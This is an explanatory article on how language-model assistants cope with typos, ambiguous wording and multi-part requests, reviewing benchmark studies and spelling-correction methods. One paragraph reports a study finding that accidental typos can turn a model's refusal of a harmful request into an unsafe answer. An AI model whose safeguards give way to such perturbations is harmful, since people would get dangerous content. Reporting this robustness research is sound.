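# How conversational assistants handle misspelled, ambiguous and multi-part requests

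## Three ways an everyday request can be hard to interpret

A conversational assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and answers them or carries them out. Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT are familiar examples. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that predicts the next piece of text. Their users type quickly and leave out whatever seems obvious to them, so an assistant regularly receives messages like this one:

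> remnd me to call the clinc and move my apointment to teusday

The user mistyped four of the twelve words, dropping a letter from "remind", "clinic" and "appointment" and swapping two letters in "Tuesday". The user also didn't say which appointment to move, and a calendar may well hold one at the clinic and another at the hairdresser. The request could mean either one reminder to make the call and move the appointment, or a reminder to call plus a calendar change that the assistant should make itself. Correcting the spelling would not resolve either ambiguity.

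A *misspelled request* contains at least one typing or spelling error. An *ambiguous request* has two or more plausible meanings that call for different responses. This includes requests that leave out a needed detail. A *compound request* asks for two or more tasks in one message. The definition of ambiguity requires different responses because almost any sentence has several conceivable meanings. "Turn off the light" is ambiguous only if more than one light is on. An assistant therefore needs facts about the user's home or calendar, as well as the words, to tell whether a request is ambiguous.

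Misspellings are minor mistakes, but ambiguous and multi-part requests are a normal part of language. People leave out what they expect a listener to fill in, and they combine several requests because it is quicker than making them separately. WRAL TechWire's *Digital assistants still struggle with human conversation* (2018) gives the example of a shopping list. A friend who hears "guacamole, chips, tortillas" understands three items, but the Google and Amazon smart speakers of that time did not quite treat the pause between items as a comma.

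In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a WhatsApp chatbot on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and coded a sample of the messages that its first 96 users typed. About 9% contained spelling errors, and 13% had several interpretations that only earlier exchanges could settle, such as "what would be a good multivitamin in my case?" (the two groups can overlap). When a message needed outside context, the previous exchange was enough in 63% of cases. In 36%, the conversation held nothing relevant, so the assistant could get the missing detail only from the user. These rates are rough because 6% of users sent 80% of the messages and the researchers recruited through personal contacts.

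Estimates of how often people make compound requests vary widely. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding*, cite an internal Amazon dataset in which about 52% of utterances express more than one intent. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) traces the same figure to a 2019 study, which found only about 2% in ATIS, a public collection of air-travel queries. The rate evidently depends on what people use the system for and how annotators count intents, so neither number is a safe estimate for assistants in general.

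### How an assistant processes a request

Older assistants matched the user's words to a fixed list of commands with blanks to fill. As late as 2023, the New York Times described Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as "command-and-control systems" that could handle a finite list of requests (quoted in Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost*).

*Conversation-Based Complex Event Management in Smart-Spaces* (Lago and Ferreira, 2018) describes Jarvis, a home-control assistant built on Google's Dialogflow platform. The developer defines a set of *intents*, each standing for one type of request, and gives each some example phrasings with blanks in them, such as "turn the @device on". When a user types "turn the kitchen light on", Dialogflow picks that intent, puts "kitchen light" in the blank and passes both to a program that operates the light. Researchers call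 picking the intent "intent detection" and filling the blank "slot filling". This approach makes work for both developers and users. Alexa developers had to anticipate exact phrases and maintain long lists of them, while users had to remember patterns such as "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]", according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer.

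A strict matcher would fail on the example message because no command begins with "remnd". Even with the spelling corrected, a reminder intent with one blank for the reminder's text would probably put everything after "remind me to" in that blank, so the user would get a single reminder and no sign that the message could be read another way.

Apple's Voice Control, which lets people operate a Mac or an iPhone by speech, is a more recent system of the older kind. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026), in *VoiceAlign*, watched 16 people use it to correct errors in short paragraphs, 20 corrections each, after a training session. A full command has up to four components in a set order, as in "insert *law* before *enforcement*". Of the 16 possible combinations of components, Voice Control accepts six. A pause of more than one or two seconds in the middle made it discard the partial command. Most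 participants at first needed three attempts per command, and about two once they had practised. They called the commands "restrictive", "programming-like" and "unnatural"; one said, "It is not natural; it is not the way we speak." The commands that failed were near misses:

| What participants said | What Voice Control required |
|---|---|
| remove [phrase] | delete [phrase] |
| fix [phrase] | correct [phrase] |
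| replace [phrase] to [phrase] | replace [phrase] with [phrase] |
| choose number [number] | choose [number] |
| delete (after selecting a word) | delete that |

A human helper would not notice the difference between the two columns. The participants were between 24 and 35, spoke fluent English without speech difficulties and had all used voice assistants before. Three attempts may well be an underestimate for the wider public.

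Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah then put a language model between the speaker and Voice Control to rewrite loose phrasings into the required form, without changing Voice Control itself. With 12 participants, this halved failed commands and cut the commands per task by a quarter. Some of that gain must come from the added layer's other features, which allowed longer pauses and showed live feedback.

An assistant built directly on a language model doesn't need a list of phrasings. Software first cuts the message into *tokens*, the words or word fragments that the model takes as input. A common word is often one token, while a misspelled one tends to break into several. The model processes these tokens together with the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools, such as a calendar or a reminder list, and infers what the user wants. It then outputs either a text answer or a *tool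 call*, a structured instruction that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. Ordinary software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which writes the reply.

For longer tasks the model writes a plan first. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) gives the request "Book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow". A possible plan has seven steps: work out the date, look up the weather, the flights and the trains, compare prices, check the user's schedule, and recommend a trip. The user named none of these steps. Having the model infer them is a great advantage over requiring a list of commands, but a wrong inference can affect every later step.

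Some newer systems still use the older steps. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, now an old model, took about 32 seconds on average to write a plan, and they estimated that some 30% of requests resemble earlier ones. Their system therefore runs intent detection and slot filling before it calls the model. It strips the details from the ticket request, leaving "Book a ticket from to". If it has a stored plan for a similar enough request, it reuses that plan with the new cities and date, though a false match gives the user a wrong response.

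By autumn 2026 the mainstream assistants had moved to language models. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, describes a new Siri that runs on one and can act inside the phone's apps. Amazon says its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, can carry out several actions in a row, such as booking a lunch table and then texting the plan to a friend. Some ordinary requests still failed. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, reported that until September 2026 Google's Gemini for Home could not combine a music command with a command for the house, so "Stop the music and turn off the living room lights" could end in an error.

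### Robustness has two parts

Engineers call a system robust if it still behaves well when the input is less than ideal. In work on language models, the word usually has a narrower, formal sense. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's outputs diverge between an input *x* and a slightly altered version *x′*. A model whose outputs barely change gets a stability score near 1. The paper also proves that a uniform cap on this divergence guarantees a high score.

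This kind of stability is part of what a user needs, as long as changes are judged by their effect on meaning rather than by the number of letters changed. "Cancel my 2 pm" and "cancel my 3 pm" differ by one character but ask for different things. Stability also doesn't help with the missing appointment in the example message, where no single result is right. For assistants, robustness should therefore mean both giving the same result when a change in wording leaves the meaning unchanged and asking or showing the alternatives when the meaning is in doubt.

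W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, published *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* in 2021 as an early draft that never became a standard. The draft recommends that designers accept a variety of words and sentences for the same command and, when input is ambiguous, prompt for clarification or offer a menu. For input errors, it recommends that the system correct what it can with high reliability, then ask the user to confirm.

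A system can handle variations in spelling and wording well but ambiguity badly, because the two require different abilities. For example, an assistant that always moves the next appointment in the calendar will respond the same way to "appointment", "apointment" and "appt", and to "move" and "reschedule". If the user has two appointments, it will often move the wrong one, however the request is worded.

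Voice Control has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It rejects "remove" where it expects "delete", yet when a user selects a word that occurs several times on the page, it numbers every occurrence and waits for the user to choose one. Participants in the VoiceAlign study found this slow, but it kept the system from editing the wrong word. Similarly, if a user asked Jarvis for "the light" in a home with a living room light and a bedroom light, it asked which one. Such checks are easy to build in the older design, because a few lines of code can test whether a blank has exactly one matching device. However, they cover only the cases the developer foresaw. In WRAL TechWire's 2018 comparison, Apple's HomePod asked "Which Giants?", since New York and San Francisco both have a team of that name, but it also added an item called "these things" to a shopping list.

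A language model copes with far more wordings, but rewording a request can still change its answer. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), swapping words while keeping the meaning lowered models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, by 7.72 percentage points on average. Changes to sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64 points. Amazon acknowledges that language models "often give different answers to the same questions", so an assistant may respond to the same request with a clarifying question one day and a guess the next.

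Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, come closest to measuring the two abilities side by side. They gave four language models written instructions for a robot and held the scene and the possible actions fixed. Some rewordings kept the task the same and others changed it. A model succeeded on a pair of instructions only if it chose the correct action for both.

| Model | Kept the action when the task stayed the same | Changed the action when the task changed |
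|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.961 | 0.843 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.814 | 0.667 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.657 | 0.471 |

All four models were better at keeping an action than at revising it. OLMo 2 beat Mistral on the unchanged tasks and lost to it on the changed ones, so the models ranked differently on the two abilities. GLM-5 dates from 2026, and the other three are small, older models. However, every instruction in the test had only one correct action, so a model that never asks a question could have scored 1.0 in both columns.

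A language model has more trouble acting on doubt than on a changed instruction, because nothing in the basic chain forces it to stop. It is trained to continue a text plausibly, and "the clinic appointment" is a plausible way to complete a request that mentions a clinic. If the calendar tool requires an appointment name, the model can supply the more likely one, and the tool receives a complete and valid instruction. Unless a developer has added a check, the software that runs the call cannot detect that the user never made the choice.

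## What misspellings do to a language model

A person can read "move my apointment to teusday" with hardly any delay, but most language models have more trouble because they work with tokens rather than letters.

### From a slipped key to unfamiliar tokens

Common typing errors include hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters, doubling a letter, catching an extra key along with the intended one, and missing the space between two words. People also leave letters out, as in three of the four misspelled words in the clinic message.

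The usual measure of how far a misspelling is from the intended word is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The basic version, Levenshtein distance, allows inserting, deleting or substituting a character. Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two adjacent letters as one change. The misspelling "apointment" is one insertion away from "appointment". "Teusday" is one swap away from "Tuesday" in Damerau–Levenshtein distance, but two substitutions away in Levenshtein distance.

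Edit distance counts changes to the letters of a word, but a language model receives tokens. A program called the tokenizer cuts each message into these tokens using a fixed vocabulary of text pieces that occurred often in a large sample of writing. Each piece has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is adjusted during training and serves as the model's starting point for what the piece means. A common word such as "appointment" usually has its own entry in the vocabulary, while the tokenizer usually has to assemble "apointment" from shorter entries. The split below is only an illustration, since vocabularies differ between models.

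| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| move my appointment to Tuesday | move · my · appointment · to · Tuesday |
| move my apointment to Tuesday | move · my · ap · oint · ment · to · Tuesday |

Because one letter is missing, the model receives three fragments that appear in many unrelated words instead of the token for "appointment", whose embedding links it to calendars and clinics.

*Token survival* is the share of the clean request's tokens that remain after the error. Here four of the five original tokens survive, or 80%. The error also added three tokens, which make up 43% of the new version. Token survival and the share of added tokens can change independently. If the user had written "um, move my appointment to Tuesday", the message would have gained tokens without losing any of the original ones.

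### From fragments to a wrong answer

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token draws information from the tokens before it in proportions, called *attention*, that add up to one. In "move my appointment to Tuesday", the tokens near the end need to draw on "appointment" for the model to pick the right calendar entry.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much attention four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to the damaged tokens that typing errors produce. With errors in 30% of the words, these tokens received between 14% and 53% of the attention, depending on the model and the kind of error. Inserted fillers such as "um" received less than 2.5%. The damaged tokens' share of the attention was often larger than their share of the prompt.

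The model evidently uses the fragments of a misspelled word to work out what the word was. When Zhu and colleagues tried to make the model ignore the fragments by turning down its attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell further, by as much as 31 percentage points on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems.

A second experiment separated two kinds of damage, wrong embeddings and misdirected attention. The researchers ran each GSM8K question in a clean and a misspelled version, then copied parts of the clean run into the misspelled one. Copying only the clean attention pattern made accuracy significantly worse in three of the four models, because attention then went to the right positions but retrieved the wrong content. Copying only the clean embeddings gave a significant gain in just one model. Copying both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three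 models. In the fourth, the original loss was too small for the percentages to mean much. The experiment used only 100 questions per condition.

The evidence that fragments cause the harm, rather than the extra length, is weaker. On 500 GSM8K questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 69.4% right on clean text and 64.2% right with neighbouring-key errors. When the researchers padded the clean questions to the same length with neutral words, it got 66.2%, which leaves a difference of two points, or ten questions, for fragmentation alone. Swapped letters broke up the text as much as neighbouring-key errors, yet accuracy with them was 68.2%. A regression on 4,160 examples gives firmer support: fragmentation was the best single predictor that a right answer would turn wrong, even after controlling for length.

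A fragmented word doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because the rest of the message may make up for it. Llama 3.1 8B gave a larger share of its attention to damaged tokens on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, than on GSM8K, but it lost several times as much accuracy on GSM8K. A passage tends to repeat its main facts, while a GSM8K arithmetic problem gives each number once. In the clinic message, "call" and "apointment" help identify "clinc", but nothing else in the message would reveal the day if the user had mistyped it beyond recognition.

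### How much accuracy typing errors cost

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of typed and spoken input. Its tool, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), alters clean questions using six kinds of change that imitate slips on a QWERTY keyboard and eleven that imitate what reaches a model after someone speaks. The researchers gave the altered questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and phi-4.

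The researchers used six benchmarks. Three, including GSM8K, contain grade-school arithmetic problems. HumanEval asks for short Python programs, and MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests. They drew 200 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, where they used all 164, and repeated the whole procedure five times, for about 550,000 graded answers. They compared each altered question with its clean version, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Because HIVE leaves numbers unchanged, the correct answer stays the same.

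The averages are relative changes. For each benchmark, Hu and colleagues divided the accuracy with errors by the accuracy without them, then took the geometric mean of the six ratios. A change of −5% would therefore take a model from 60% of questions correct to about 57%. The examples in the table come from a question about sheets of paper.

| Typing error | Example | Relative change in accuracy |
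|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letter (a control) | pazer | −5.9% |
| Neighbouring key | paoer | −5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | sehets | −2.8% |
| Extra key caught | pasd | −2.1% |
| Letter doubled | papper | −1.4% |
| Space missed | aweek | −0.9% |

The average over the six is −3.0%, or a little under two percentage points. The two most damaging errors replace a letter, while the other four leave every original letter in place. HIVE has no error that drops a letter, so its results don't directly cover "remnd" or "clinc". The smallest effects are also hard to tell from noise in any single answer. When the researchers scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

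The number of errors mattered much more than their kind. Hu and colleagues reran the typing errors at increasing rates on two models and three benchmarks. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. On GSM8K it was down 30 to 40 points once every word had an error. Concentrated errors also hurt more than scattered ones. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice the damage of one error in each of 50%, probably because a reader can guess a word with one wrong letter from its context but not a word with three.

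The 12% figure may not carry over to everyday requests. The benchmark questions average about 41 words, so 12% means roughly five misspelled words and 36 correct ones. In an eight-word command, a single typing error reaches that rate, and the model has far less context for recovering the word. The clinic message has errors in a third of its words. However, a short command rarely requires several steps of arithmetic. None of these studies tested short requests separately.

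Hu and colleagues ran each clean and altered question through the tokenizer of the model under test to find out what the damaging changes have in common. Across 18 kinds of typed and spoken changes, token survival had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, out of a possible 1, compared with only −0.28 for the share of added tokens. Edit distance predicted the change less well than token survival because equal distances could have very different effects. With 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4.

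Token survival is only a rough guide. The correlation is based on 18 averages, and it cannot show why any particular answer went wrong. Token loss also doesn't explain all of the harm, since inserting fillers into a clean question kept 94.7% of its tokens but still lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

### Rewritten speech does more harm than typing

Hu and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each written question as a person might say it, once casually and once as in a prepared talk. Because dictation tools now often tidy up speech before sending it on, the researchers also made cleaned-up and compressed versions of the casual transcript. These spoken versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7%, or 6.2 points. Accuracy fell by 4.1% with the prepared style, 7.4% with the casual style and 24.1% with the compressed version, which shortened and reordered the question and kept only about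 half of the original tokens.

Removing the fillers from the casual transcript recovered none of the lost accuracy. The sentence structure hurt accuracy more. The researchers examined 20 GSM8K questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the written style but wrongly in the casual style. None of the mistakes was a calculation error, and in 11 cases the model had lost a fact or attached it to the wrong thing. One question concerned two DVDs that can each be played 1,000 times and had already been played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model correctly computed (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 remaining plays. In the spoken version, the 1,000-play limit appeared in the middle of a long run-on sentence. The model applied that limit to both DVDs together and computed 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

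When models had to work out and write an answer, they scored 6 to 7 points lower on spoken questions than on typed ones, in every combination of model and benchmark. There was no difference on multiple-choice tests. Memorisation of benchmark questions explains little of the gap, since about 79% of it remained on newly written arithmetic problems.

The HIVE transcripts don't come from real speech, so they lack the mistakes that speech recognition makes, which matter a great deal for people with speech impairments. Substituting words that sound alike, such as "weak" for "week", changed accuracy by only 0.4%, but HIVE made at most three such substitutions per question and excluded number words.

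### Why estimates of the damage differ

Other studies of typing errors report anything from almost no loss in performance to a very large one, partly because they generate the errors differently. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates real typing habits. It uses each language's keyboard layout and places errors more often in longer words and later in a word. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. Like HIVE, it leaves numbers untouched. At least 15 people per language judged whether its errors looked natural. In English they accepted about 10 of 15 sentences, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 from a generator that ignored the keyboard.

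Scores depended heavily on which generator produced the typing errors. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on grade-school arithmetic in four languages. At a 40% typing-error rate, it scored 42.7 with MulTypo's errors and 26.0 with the naive ones. At 70%, the scores were 38.8 and 12.0. The researchers suggest that models handle realistic errors better because similar ones appear in their training text.

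The main test covered 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. With errors at a rate of 10%, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its score and the smallest lost 9.9%. The OLMo models showed the same pattern, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. The models held up well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but much less well at arithmetic.

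The effect of misspellings also varied by language. At the 10% rate, Gemma scored slightly higher on English with errors than without, but its score fell 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. An English benchmark will therefore tend to understate the problem for people who type in other scripts. Zhao and colleagues modelled only physical keyboards, so these figures don't cover thumb typing on a phone, where autocorrection also changes the errors.

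*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with MulTypo's errors. The next table compares some of its GSM8K results with those of Zhu and colleagues, with errors introduced at a rate of 10% in both studies.

| Model | Study | Correct without errors | Correct with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
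| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Liu and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Liu and colleagues | 76.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Zhu and colleagues | 84.5% | 70.6% (neighbouring key), 56.9% (swapped letters) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhu and colleagues | 69.8% | 51.8% (neighbouring key), 42.0% (swapped letters) |

Models of similar size lost two or three points in the MulTypo study and 14 to 28 in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The most likely reason is that MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the GSM8K failures in their study. If an error turns "24" into "42", the question has a different correct answer and no model could recover the original. This would also explain why swapped letters did the most damage in their arithmetic test but little in HIVE. A score on such a test reflects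 both the model's tolerance for misspelling and the share of questions that the errors made unanswerable.

Human checks by Liu and colleagues show how large that share can become. Raters compared 135 misspelled prompts with the originals and judged whether each kept its meaning and the information needed for the task. They found that 88.3% did at an error rate of 10%, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. GPT-5.2 still answered 91.0% of the GSM8K questions correctly at the highest rate, while Qwen2.5 7B fell to 68.1%.

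The same errors affected GPT-5.2 differently depending on the task. At the 70% rate, it lost 5.8 points on GSM8K and less than one point on AlpacaFarm, where a second language model judges which of two replies is better. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a reply follows instructions such as including a certain word, the share of fully correct replies dropped from 78.4% to 52.9%. Some of this loss comes from the test, since a misspelling may change the word an instruction requires. This result is still the closest to an assistant's work, because moving an appointment also requires getting particular details exactly right.

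Most of the other benchmarks put errors only in the question and leave the instructions clean, but in a message to an assistant, the misspelled text is the instruction. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* reports that small edits to only the instructions substantially lowered the performance of Llama 3 and Flan-T5, two older open models.

#### Second-language English and typing errors together

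People who write in a second language make typing errors too, and Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the two kinds of difficulty simply add up. They rewrote each prompt by rule to imitate the English of speakers of eight other languages, for instance by dropping articles or changing the word order, and then added MulTypo's errors. If Δ is the loss relative to the clean prompt, their measure of interaction is

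δ = (Δ second-language + Δ typing) − Δ combined.

A δ near zero means the combined loss is about the sum of the separate losses. A positive δ means it is smaller than the sum, and a negative δ means it is larger. For example, the Arabic-style rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score on GSM8K from 96.8% to 71.7%, a loss of 25.1 points. Typing errors at the 70% rate lowered it by 5.8 points, so the separate losses sum to 30.9. With both, the model scored 64.6%, a loss of 32.2 points, so δ is −1.3. Across all models, languages and error rates, the average δ on GSM8K was close to zero. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B had a δ of about 11 points, so the two effects overlapped heavily.

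The second-language style hurt GPT-5.2's arithmetic far more than the misspellings did. However, the raters found that only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the language, kept their meaning and key information, so much of the loss could come from rules that distorted the question. The rewritten prompts are a poor stand-in for those of real second-language writers, who generally know what they want to ask and usually keep the important details.

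#### Tests on stronger models

Few researchers have tested typing errors on the strongest models of 2026. The newest model in the studies discussed here is GPT-5.4, which is no longer the strongest available. It did worse than one would expect from GPT-5.2's results. Zhu and colleagues gave it 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with errors in 10% of the words. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning mode on, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, the largest loss of any model they tested.

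Damaged numbers can explain only part of this, because three of the four benchmarks don't involve arithmetic. The contrast with GPT-5.2 may also come from how the misspellings were generated. Zhu and colleagues changed a random letter in each chosen word, while MulTypo follows rules about where people make typing mistakes. No one has tested both models on the same errors. The safest reading is that strong models handle a few realistic misspellings well, at least in English and when the errors don't affect details that determine the answer.

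### Health questions and harmful requests

Losing a few points of accuracy matters more when the question is about someone's health. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. The models had to name the emotion in a message, assign a medical abstract to a type of disease and answer questions about a patient's notes. Joshi introduced typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones or removed words, each at three levels.

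In 151 of 270 conditions, performance either improved or fell by less than 5%. Typing errors did fairly little harm, and missing words did much more. In a summary of 24 conditions for each kind of change, 15 of those with typing errors were stable or better and none collapsed, which Joshi defined as losing more than half of the original performance. Of those with missing words, 8 were stable and 4 collapsed. This makes sense because a misspelled word keeps most of its letters. If a question about a drug's effect on a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes) is missing the word "icterus", the model has no way to recover the symptom.

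In the 38 conditions where performance improved, the higher scores do not necessarily reflect better classification. Joshi gives the example of an abstract on gallbladder cancer that the dataset labels as a digestive disease. The model classified it as a tumour until an error in "carcinoma" or "cancer" made it switch to the expected label. The first answer was reasonable, and the misspelling raised the score by hiding the most important word in the text.

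An earlier study, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, all now old, on messages that patients might send to a clinic. The researchers altered the messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice, including typing errors, extra spaces, all capitals and dramatic or informal language. For each message, they asked the model whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or get a further resource such as a lab test. Models give varying answers even to identical messages, so the researchers counted only changes beyond that normal variation.

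Typing errors changed the models' advice about managing at home in 7.0% more cases than would have changed anyway. This figure counts changes in either direction, as does the paper's overall range of 7 to 9 percent, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described that range as an increase in suggestions to self-manage. With typing errors, cases where a model newly told a patient to manage at home rose by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero. Cases where that advice was wrong, in the clinicians' judgment, rose by 1.8 points. Dramatic and informal language had a much larger effect, changing the advice in 12.9% more cases and raising wrong advice to manage at home by 5.9 points.

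The same researchers also tested diagnosis from longer case descriptions and simulated conversations, where typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Putting the text in capitals, adding exclamation marks or changing the patient's gender lowered it by nearly the same amount, which suggests that misspelling itself was not the main cause. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the style of a case description changed but its medical content did not.

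Misspellings can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, even when they are accidental and not an attempt to get around its rules. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) gave several open models harmful questions containing small changes of the kind people make by accident, such as typing errors and rewordings. These changes could turn an unsafe answer into a refusal, or a refusal into an unsafe answer.

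### Attempts to repair the damage

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has given the best result so far, though in a very small test. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with and without reasoning on the same 164 GSM8K questions. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by 6.8 points without reasoning and by 1.8 points with it. The loss from random wrong letters fell from 7.3 points to nothing measurable.

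The reasoning step helped little with rewritten speech. The casual style lowered scores by 6.4 points without it and 5.5 with it, while the loss from the compressed version grew from 27.0 to 33.5. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether tokens survive, but letter replacement destroys tokens too. A simpler explanation is that a model with room to reason can work out a misspelled word from its remaining letters, but has no similar clues to a fact that a rewrite has dropped or rearranged.

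GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with a larger loss when reasoning was on. These conflicting results come from one model tested on one benchmark and another tested on four, so it remains unclear whether turning on reasoning mode protects users who mistype.

Hu and colleagues tried light retraining as a remedy on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional values and leaves the original ones fixed. They took the questions that the model answered correctly in their clean form and trained it to give the same answers to the altered versions. They reported results only for the spoken styles. Before training, the model scored 60.9% on clean questions and 57.2% on the casual style. Strong training closed the gap, but mainly by lowering the clean score to 58.0%, while the casual score rose to 58.3%. Weaker training barely changed the clean score (60.3%)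 and did not improve the casual one (56.5%). The training might work differently on typing errors, since they change the text in more regular ways.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding more worked examples to the prompt raised a model's scores but barely changed the loss from typing errors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also raised scores without making models more tolerant of misspellings. Making models larger helped only in part. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters kept about the same score on BoolQ but still lost 13 points on GSM8K with swapped letters.

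Zhu and colleagues tried correcting questions before the model answered them, with a spellchecker and, separately, with a language model, but neither consistently recovered the lost accuracy. They argue that such methods fix either the damaged content or the misdirected attention, when both need fixing. That can't be the whole explanation for a spellchecker, because a perfect correction would restore the original question. The failures must come from missing or wrong corrections. A spellchecker can't detect that "42" should have been "24", and when a misspelling could stand for several words, it may replace a visible error with a correctly spelled word the user didn't mean.

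## Words with more than one plausible correction

"Teusday" is safe to correct because only one word is a plausible match. Other typos produce a different real word or could be a misspelling of either of two words, and then what the assistant does depends on which correction it chooses.

A misspelling can produce another real word. An early version of the Arabic language model Jais received a question about the physical benefits of *al-siyām* (fasting), but one wrong letter had turned the word into *al-sayyād* (the hunter). The model explained the benefits of hunting, according to *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' report on their newest models. A name can also be either a misspelling or correct as written. In another example from the report, a user who asks for a comparison of start-ups in Riyadh and "Duba" may mean Dubai or the Saudi city of Duba. Speech recognition can also produce words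 that merely sound right, such as "a sink" for the programming term "async", an example from *Lost in Transcription* (2026). A spellchecker that looks only for unknown words would flag none of these, because they are all real words or names.

### The noisy-channel rule

Spelling correctors have long chosen between candidates with a rule called the *noisy channel*. It treats the typist as an unreliable channel that sometimes garbles the intended word:

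P(intended word | typed word) ∝ P(intended word) × P(typed word | intended word)

The first factor on the right, the *prior*, is how often people mean that word. The second, the *likelihood*, is the probability that someone who meant that word would type what appeared. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives its probability.

Suppose a user types "send it to Jon" and has contacts named John and Jan. The user writes to Jan more often, but leaving the "h" out of "John" is an easier slip than typing "o" for "a", because those keys are on opposite sides of the keyboard.

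| Intended name | Prior | Likelihood of typing "Jon" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.0030 | 68% |
| Jan | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 32% |

John is the better guess, even though the user writes to Jan more than twice as often. But an assistant that always chose John in this situation would send about one message in three to the wrong person.

The result also depends heavily on how often the user messages each person. If nine in ten messages went to Jan, she would be the more likely recipient, at 64%. The model of typing errors matters just as much. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of how people interpret faulty sentences, takes the prior from language models and assumes that the likelihood falls as Damerau–Levenshtein distance grows. "John" and "Jan" are both one change away from "Jon", so under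 that assumption the two slips are equally likely and Jan is the more likely recipient, at 70%. Neither version allows for a new colleague who is called Jon and isn't in the contacts yet.

The surrounding words can improve the prior. If the user then writes "she needs it by noon", John becomes much less likely. However, *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) points out that a corrector working this way uses its own earlier corrections as context, so one mistake can lead to another.

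The rule can also pick the wrong word. *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) describes a well-known case from 1990 in which a noisy-channel corrector changed "acress" to "acres" when the writer meant "actress".

Typos that produce real words are harder to correct, because the corrector must first detect an error in a correctly spelled word. *Correcting Real-Word Spelling Errors* (2023) describes a solution that Mays, Damerau and Mercer published in 1991. They assumed a fixed probability that the typist typed the intended word, and divided the remainder equally among similar words. If that probability is 0.99 and there are ten similar words (illustrative figures again), each of the ten gets 0.001. The corrector then replaces the typed word only if the alternative makes the sentence more than 990 times as probable. This protects unusual words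 that the user typed on purpose, but it also leaves "lunch with Dan" uncorrected when the user meant "lunch with Jan", since both phrases are ordinary.

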